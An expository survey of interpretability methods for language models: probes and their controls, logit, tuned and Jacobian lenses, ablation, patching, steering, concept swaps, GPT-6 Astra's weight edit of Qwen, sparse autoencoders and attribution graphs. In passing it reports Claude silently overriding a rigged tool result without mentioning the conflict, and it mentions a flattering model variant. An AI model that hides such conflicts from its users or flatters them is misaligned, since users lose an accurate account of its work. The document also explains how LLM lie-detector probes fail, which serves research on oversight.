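Researchers can design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same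 position. All 50 of the main probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. The average gap was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control with random tags catches memorization, but not a probe that has picked up a different property that correlates with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in concluding that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

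A probe trained to detect truth might detect likelihood instead, because true sentences also tend to be likely. For Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text was 0.85. For negated statements about cities, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the country the model finds most probable after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance at identifying truth on datasets where the more probable statements tended to be false. The truth probes must therefore have used something other than likelihood.

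The truth probes also worked on unrelated subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The training data had to include both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, presumably to keep the probes from relying on a property that goes with truth in one kind of statement and falsehood in the other. Because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

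Results on more varied material are less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of several tasks, including question answering, and most probes failed on tasks they weren't trained on, except closely related ones. When training forced the probes to use few entries of the activation, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries.

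*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested earlier probes built to detect lies. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on a dataset in which the model plays a character with false beliefs. All the earlier probes except one, whose scores were consistently inverted, fell below chance on a second dataset, designed to separate telling the truth from doing what the prompt asks. The probes had apparently learned to detect compliance, which usually accompanies truth in ordinary examples. A new probe, trained on data in which compliance and truth were not linked, scored perfectly on the second dataset and on two similar ones.

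A high score on held-out examples from the same dataset means only that a probe can separate those examples using the activations. Control tasks and new datasets can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. Even a probe that passes every such test may detect information that the model never uses.

### Three lenses

A lens takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's own last operations to it, which are normalization and multiplication by the unembedding matrix, W_U. A researcher can then see which tokens score highest. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the vector before these operations. In the formulas below, h is the residual stream after layer ℓ.

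| Lens | Formula | Error it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U · norm(h)) | none; this is the baseline |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h + c_ℓ)) | earlier layers represent information differently from the last one |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)) | the tuned lens skips ahead to the model's answer |

The logit lens (2020) shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It takes very little compute and often works well near the end of a network, but it can produce gibberish in earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is representational drift, meaning that the same information can lie in different directions at different layers.

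Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "been" from the second. A middle layer has stored the idea of a spider in the second dimension, and later layers will move it to the first. The vector is now (0, 1), so the logit lens ranks "been" above "spider". Moving the idea to the first dimension, as the later layers would, changes the vector to (1, 0), and "spider" ranks first.

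The tuned lens learns such a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector c_ℓ. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the language model itself stays frozen. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions from much earlier layers.

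Matching the final prediction is a questionable goal for finding out what the model is computing at an intermediate step. If the prompt is about spiders and the answer is "eight", the training rewards a translation that turns early signs of the question into "eight" and loses "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from c_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

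Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, multiplies the activation by the average effect that layer ℓ has on present and later outputs. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number in a final residual-stream vector changes when the j-th number in h changes slightly. The lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

over many prompts, every token position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. In one prompt, a little more of the spider concept might make "eight" more likely, and in another "web". Averaging over unrelated text mostly cancels such effects and keeps what they have in common, which is that the model becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point.

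Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, and the same passes yield the matrices for all layers. A model with a width of 4,096 needs about 4.1 million passes for the 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, although researchers can run many in a batch. Ten prompts, or about 41,000 passes, were enough to beat the other two lenses. Once J_ℓ is computed, each reading takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

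### The spider prompt, layer by layer

The article *J-Space* compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, at the last token of the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown give generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the top tokens shift to body parts, including "legs" and "claws". This order matches the two steps the question seems to require, identifying the animal and then recalling its legs. *J-Space* points out that such a list is especially convincing to someone who already knows the answer, and this is only one prompt.

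Gurnee and colleagues made a broader comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. At one chosen token position per prompt, they recorded the concept's best rank across all layers under each lens. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the concepts in the poetry and word-association sets.

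On one two-step question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but in the layers below it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The ranking reverses for predicting the next token, where the tuned lens is the best of the three at every depth and the J-lens is the worst through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore still the better choice for finding out when a model settles on its answer.

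### Why the J-lens works better

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, gives one explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request. A learned translation like the tuned lens can use anything that tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change to the activation too small to trigger the processing behind those conclusions, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

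*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, J_ℓ would equal the matrix that ordinary least-squares regression finds when predicting the average of the present and future final vectors from h. Much of the J-lens's advantage could therefore come from covering everything the model may say later, whereas the tuned lens predicts only the next token. In Nanda's reading of Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, which fits this explanation.

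However, activations are far from Gaussian. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, note that a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and offer a different account. They show that the J-lens gives most weight to directions with three properties. A small change along the direction has a large effect on the final layer, the effect is similar at different later tokens, and it is similar in different contexts. In symbols, the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is

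‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the effect, and ρ_τ and ρ_c measure its consistency across tokens and contexts on a scale from 0 to 1. If v has a large effect that points one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the average is zero and the lens is blind to it. In four open models, the directions that the J-lens ranked highest scored above random directions on all three measures.

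It is less clear how far ahead the effects captured by the J-lens extend. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a token to its own output or a nearby one, while others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at finding intermediate concepts. In *J-space, open models*, an informal study that an AI system ran and wrote up largely by itself, Elie reports that at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached even the next token. This is consistent with the importance of nearby outputs, but a more careful study needs to confirm it.

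### The J-space

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space, given by the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore considered only combinations of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is their name for the set of vectors that such combinations can produce. Despite its name, it is not a separate region of the network or a fixed set of dimensions.

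To estimate how many directions are in use at once, they approximated an activation by adding J-lens directions one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The median number of directions was about 25 in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the network. The chosen directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation between activations therefore lies outside the J-space, and seems to include a lot of information about syntax and other bookkeeping.

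Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared among the top 25 tokens at any given comma, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. The model had apparently represented the category, which the lens displayed as tokens for individual members.

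A small share of variance also doesn't imply little importance, since a direction along which activations hardly vary can still have a large effect on the output. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Measuring how much the J-space matters to the model's answers requires experiments that swap one concept for another through the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also liken the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a comparison that Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues debate in invited commentaries.

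### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has a vocabulary of single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to realize that they belong together. Concepts that match no token may not show up at all. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that spiders have eight legs or that there are eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings in the middle layers that they could not interpret.

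J-lens readings from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. These layers may contain little that the model could put into words, the lens may be unable to decode what they contain, or both. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B give some support to the second explanation but do not rule out the first. The J-lens replaces all the layers after the one being read with a single matrix, and the resulting error grows with the number of layers replaced.

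More seriously, a model can use information that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage broken into lines of similar length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. When asked how long the lines were, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions in the prompt. They found the same pattern across eleven passages. The lens seems to pick up information that a model is ready to report or reason with, and can miss what it uses routinely. A concept's absence from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

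### Nanda's reproduction

Most of the figures above come from Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. After Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft of its paper, he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. They also had to write new test sets suited to a weaker model, so differences in the results do not always indicate a flaw in the original experiments.

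| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | reproduced |
| Typos | reproduced |
| Word associations | low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Naming a concept the model has chosen | weak positive effect |
| Keeping a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | apparent success, with a simpler explanation |
| Poetry | not reproduced |
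| Arithmetic | not reproduced |

Nanda counts the word associations as a success, because the test accepted only one correct word where several would have been reasonable. The two-step questions are more troubling, because altering the direction for the final answer always changed the output more than altering the one for the intermediate concept, even though the lens seemed to find that concept. Nanda suspects that the questions relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related, so "France" could rank highly just because the model was already going to answer "Paris". It is hard to explain in this way why, in Claude, altering the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than altering the answer. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the reproduction or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

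Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. The group also found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" ranked highly when the model processed ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and puns, and did so much less often for Wikipedia articles. Nanda describes these results as preliminary, but they illustrate how much the readings depend on which words and phrases have their own tokens.

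Nanda accepts the paper's main claims, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens can read part of it. But Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and would like more data on how often this happens. For now, Nanda recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, which researchers need to test by other means.

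Researchers can try this with existing tools. Gurnee and colleagues have published their code, Neuronpedia lets visitors apply the J-lens to open models in a browser, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for eight models. A well-equipped laboratory can also compute lenses for larger models. Nanda's group computed one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight NVIDIA H200 processors, and it did reasonably well on their tests.

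## Does the model use what can be read from it?

A probe or a lens can find information that doesn't affect the model's answer. For example, if the later layers multiply a direction by zero, a probe can still read it perfectly, but the model's output doesn't depend on it.

Anthropic's paper on the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes a less artificial case. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language, along with one of four tasks: continue the passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French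 while Claude processed the question. Claude said the language was French and, when asked for an author, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it.

The results were similar for eight passages. Claude apparently uses another representation of the language for routine writing. The lens readings alone could not have shown which tasks depended on which representation. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

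### Removing, copying and adding

Ablation removes something. A researcher replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zeros or with its average over many other prompts, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the result with the normal output. To remove a single direction v of length 1 from the residual stream, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

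h′ = h − (v·h)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), removing the component of h along v leaves (3, 0). A large change in the output after the removal is evidence that the model needed that component.

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to find out which tasks depend on the J-space. At every token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten J-lens directions with the strongest activation. They kept the direction for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, because deleting the answer would have proved little. In the strongest of three versions of the ablation, Claude's accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate steps in the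 text.

Activation patching copies something from one run into another. It needs two prompts with different answers, preferably with the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. The clean prompt could be "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and the corrupted prompt "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once with a single activation replaced by the clean one. A common measure is the logit for "8" minus the logit for "6". Suppose the three runs give these values:

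| Run | Logit for "8" minus logit for "6" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 3 |
| Corrupted | −1 |
| Corrupted, with one clean activation | 2 |

The patch has restored this share of the difference:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. With a logit difference of 2, "8" is already about 7.4 times as likely as "6", so a study that counted only final answers would record this patch as a full success.

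The score also depends on where the researcher patches. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always gives a score of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Researchers therefore repeat the test at many layers and positions to find where the information starts to matter. They can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the clean activation rather than whether that activation is enough to change the answer.

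Patching can check the order of steps that a lens suggests. While Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. In a separate patching experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that activations at the same depths affected the answer.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength. The vector v can be the difference between average activations on two kinds of text, or it can come from a lens. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, from the J-lens directions of a few relevant words. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviours that a few words cannot capture.

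Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but the model may not use that direction when nobody intervenes. Steering is therefore weaker evidence about normal operation than ablation or patching.

### Swapping one concept for another

The exchange of Spanish and French was a swap in lens coordinates, which removes one concept and adds another in the same step. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for the two concepts. The researchers compute

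c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two amounts, c, that best reproduce h from the two directions. (Simple dot products would count any overlap between the directions twice.) If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of h stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the prompt about the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Another prompt asked for a rhyme to "The soldier marched into the night". Claude would have written "coming fight", but after a swap of "fight" for "light" it wrote "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so Claude must have used the planned rhyme to choose that word. In a set of 50 two-step questions, the new answer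 ranked first after the swap in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They also tested whether one swap works for several questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. Four items make 12 ordered pairs, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The answer that fit the new item came first in 76 trials (40%). When the researchers doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, it came first in 101 (53%).

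Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words were the most weakly present and swapped poorly. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it along directions that do not match the tokens for number words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

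A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a concept. In the test with lines of similar length, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where Claude broke its own lines, although Claude was evidently tracking their length. When the researchers asked for the length directly, the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Successful swaps are more informative, but they show only that changing the direction can change the answer in those prompts.

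### When a causal test misleads

Interventions can create activations that the model never produces by itself. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that one number in layer 2 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Setting it to zero would move it about 40 standard deviations, and the later layers might fail just because they never received such a value in training. Replacing it with its average, or with its value from a real run, avoids this problem. Strong steering and double-strength swaps can also produce unnatural activations. In the example with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", a double-strength swap would leave −3 and 9. The 25 extra successes at double strength are therefore weaker evidence about how Claude normally works than the first 76. For added vectors, a useful control is a random vector of the same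 length, which shows whether any change of that size would have had the same effect.

Backup paths can hide a component's effect. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit for "8", and a later head B adds nothing when A is intact but adds 2 when A is ablated. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged, so A looks irrelevant even though it normally supplies the full 2. The logit does fall by 2 if a researcher ablates both heads, or ablates A while holding B at its value from the normal run.

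Gurnee and colleagues also held activations fixed to find which part of a representation carried an effect. For two-step questions, they used average activations to build a probe for the unspoken intermediate concept, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone produced the new answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part again while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the outside part's effect had evidently passed through the J-space, so most of what the probe detected had little direct effect on the answer.

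A direction can also contain more than its label suggests. Because spiders have eight legs, the direction for "spider" might include some of the direction for "8", and swapping it would then change the answer without any reasoning about spiders. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that Claude used the concept before it had computed the answer. The country swaps are a further check, because some of the direction for "Beijing" in the country's direction could not explain why Claude also answered "Asia". Nanda's group did not find such clear evidence on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the conclusion may not hold for all models.

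Finally, an intervention can damage the model so badly that it does worse at everything. Researchers then can't learn anything about the component from a fall in accuracy. To guard against this, they can also test the model on unrelated tasks and ordinary text prediction. The J-space ablation passed this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because most predictions on ordinary text changed far less than the answers to two-step questions. When Gurnee and colleagues used a similar ablation to study how Claude describes its own experiences, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed in any other way. Larger models still wrote coherently in the same experiment, and random changes of equal size had little effect on their descriptions.

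### GPT-6 Astra edits another model

A researcher can make an intervention permanent by editing the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to do this to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues call the approach weight-space programming and predict that language models will soon optimize network weights by reasoning about them.

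Qwen3.5-0.8B had a particular fault that Astra could repair. It often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to reconstruct what Astra did:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive version and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran them through Qwen and subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the loop direction, u.
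3. In the MLPs of layers 15 and 19, it looked for columns of the output matrix that wrote strongly along u.
4. It changed each chosen column w to w − α(u·w)u and tried different values of α on practice problems.

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of a column that lies along u. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses that part and makes it five times as large, and applied this to 64 columns in each layer. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. It raised accuracy on the practice problems from about 9% to 55%. An edit along a random direction raised it only to 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

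On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. The edit also raised the score on an instruction-following test from 21% to 62%. It probably helped by removing an obstacle rather than by adding mathematical skill. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

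### Objections to the headline

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, argues that the announcement treats two different techniques as one. In some experiments, Astra read the raw weights of small networks, with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights, and could tell without tools, for instance, which of several simple games a network played. For Qwen, which has about 800 million weights, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Honnibal considers this useful work of a kind that human engineers already do, and not evidence that Astra can understand a language model by reading its weights. One of the other experiments supports this view. Even with Python, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M flattered its users, and it succeeded only after it could see attention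 patterns.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, similarly argues that a competent researcher would try much the same method, comparing activations on looping and normal text and then weakening the weights responsible. (Goedecke writes that the loops began after 32,000 tokens, but that was the maximum answer length.) Even the experiments without tools may be less remarkable than they seem. Goedecke shows that a simple heat map of the first layer reveals the layout of several of the games, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for three of the four games from an open-weight model on a laptop.

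Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a form of steering. At each token, the edited layers add a multiple of u to the residual stream, as in h + αv, but with α depending on the current activations. They do credit Astra with one good choice. Computing the direction from short invented texts worked much better than computing it from Qwen's own output.

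These objections concern how new the method is and how much it demonstrates about Astra, not the improvement itself. When Syed reran the edited model with the same settings, 52.1% of its answers were finished and correct. It is less certain that Astra could reliably produce such an improvement. Maier notes that there was only one attempt for each budget of model runs, and that the attempt with 25 runs reached just 14.1%. The original study also didn't compare the edit with methods that need less compute, but others soon did. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for columns and strengths with an optimization that took a few minutes. It matched the MATH-500 score (51.7% against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test) while changing an eighth as many weights.

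### Three vectors with the same effect

Syed approached the loops with ordinary training, but trained only the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the largest gradients. The training data was the model's own correct answers to other problems. Many of these weights multiply activations that hardly vary, such as the one that averages −2.69. Changing such a weight adds almost the same amount to the residual stream at every token, so Syed suspected that the edit acted as a steering vector.

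To test this, Syed trained only the four columns attached to the most constant activations, which lie in the first three layers. He then averaged the vector that the edit added in each layer and used hooks to add the three averages to the original model. The table gives results on the first 96 problems of MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Correct | Answers that finished their reasoning |
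|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 1 of 96 |
| Trained columns | 42.7% | 69 of 96 |
| Original plus three vectors | 45.8% | 57 of 96 |

The last two rows differ in accuracy by three problems, so the vectors explain the edit's effect on accuracy well. They give a less complete explanation of its effect on finishing. On stored reasoning texts, the steered and edited models had the same most probable next token 98.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the original and edited models.

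Switching the model's thinking mode off, the simplest alternative, gives 41.0% on all 500 problems. Steering therefore makes the thinking mode usable within 4,096 tokens, but at that length it improves little on switching the mode off. The training also did not help on every task. A larger version of the edit raised accuracy on school mathematics from 13.6% to 56.1%, but accuracy on programming problems fell from 27.4% to 23.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

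Syed also trained weights at random positions. Training 1,398 weights at random positions gave 16.3% on MATH-500, compared with 42.9% for the same number at the positions with the largest gradients. With 139,750 weights, random positions reached 43.4%, about the same as selected positions. Astra's edit changes almost as many weights, so its size alone doesn't show that Astra found the few weights responsible for the fault.

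The two edits also work differently. Syed's vectors are almost at right angles to Astra's loop direction. On looping text, his edit changes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and that direction by less than 0.01, whereas Astra's lowers it from about 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15. Both edits stop many of the loops, and combining them, with Syed's at half strength, scored 62.2% with the longer token limit. Since Syed's edit stops many of them while barely changing this similarity, the success of Astra's edit does not establish that the loop direction causes the loops.

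## Should a model be described by neurons, learned features or sentences?

In each of these experiments, researchers first chose a property, such as truth, a spider or a loop, and then looked for a direction that corresponds to it. This method misses properties nobody thought to look for. A fuller description needs general units that can account for any activation. Researchers have proposed using the model's own neurons, features that a second network learns from the activations, or sentences that a second language model writes to describe the activations.

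### Neurons and superposition

The neurons in the MLP layers are the obvious choice, because the model already computes their activations. But many of the first neurons that researchers examined were polysemantic, meaning that they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image-recognition model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, in directions 120 degrees apart:

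spider = (1, 0)

violin = (−0.5, 0.87)

tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only "spider" is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves only "spider", at the correct strength. If "spider" and "violin" are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only for features that are rarely active together. The second neuron, viewed alone, responds to violins and, with the opposite sign, to taxes.

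Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. With two neurons, for example, two features could lie at right angles along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons and the features don't overlap. A rotation would be enough to give each feature its own neuron.

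### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to recover the features before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a model's saved activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

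ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. In the example above, the activation (1, 0) equals one unit of "spider", or two units of "spider" plus one each of "violin" and "tax". Both combinations reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours using "spider" alone.

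The columns of W_dec normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty also makes the strengths too low. With λ = 0.2, the best value for "spider" is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of f.

An early SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. After training, researchers label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. They can then test the label by having another model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. An SAE can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers open-source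 software that writes and scores labels automatically. These labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but its input is the MLP's input, x, and it learns to predict the MLP's output:

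f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ Σ f_i

Each feature now has one fixed direction that activates it and another that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers replace every MLP with a transcoder, and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt. The path from one feature to the next is then linear. At a single token position, feature i contributes

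f_i × (e_j · d_i)

to the input of a later feature j, where d_i is the direction that feature i adds and e_j is the direction that activates feature j. Suppose a "spider" feature has strength 3 and the dot product is 0.5. It then contributes 1.5 to a "number of legs" feature. If that feature's total input is 2, "spider" supplied three quarters of it.

Repeating this for every pair of features gives an attribution graph, which traces one output token back through the features to the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies them to a mechanism that researchers already understood.

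Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an attribution graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that contradicted its tool's output. They asked Claude to do a sum with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, which Claude had computed while reading the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output.

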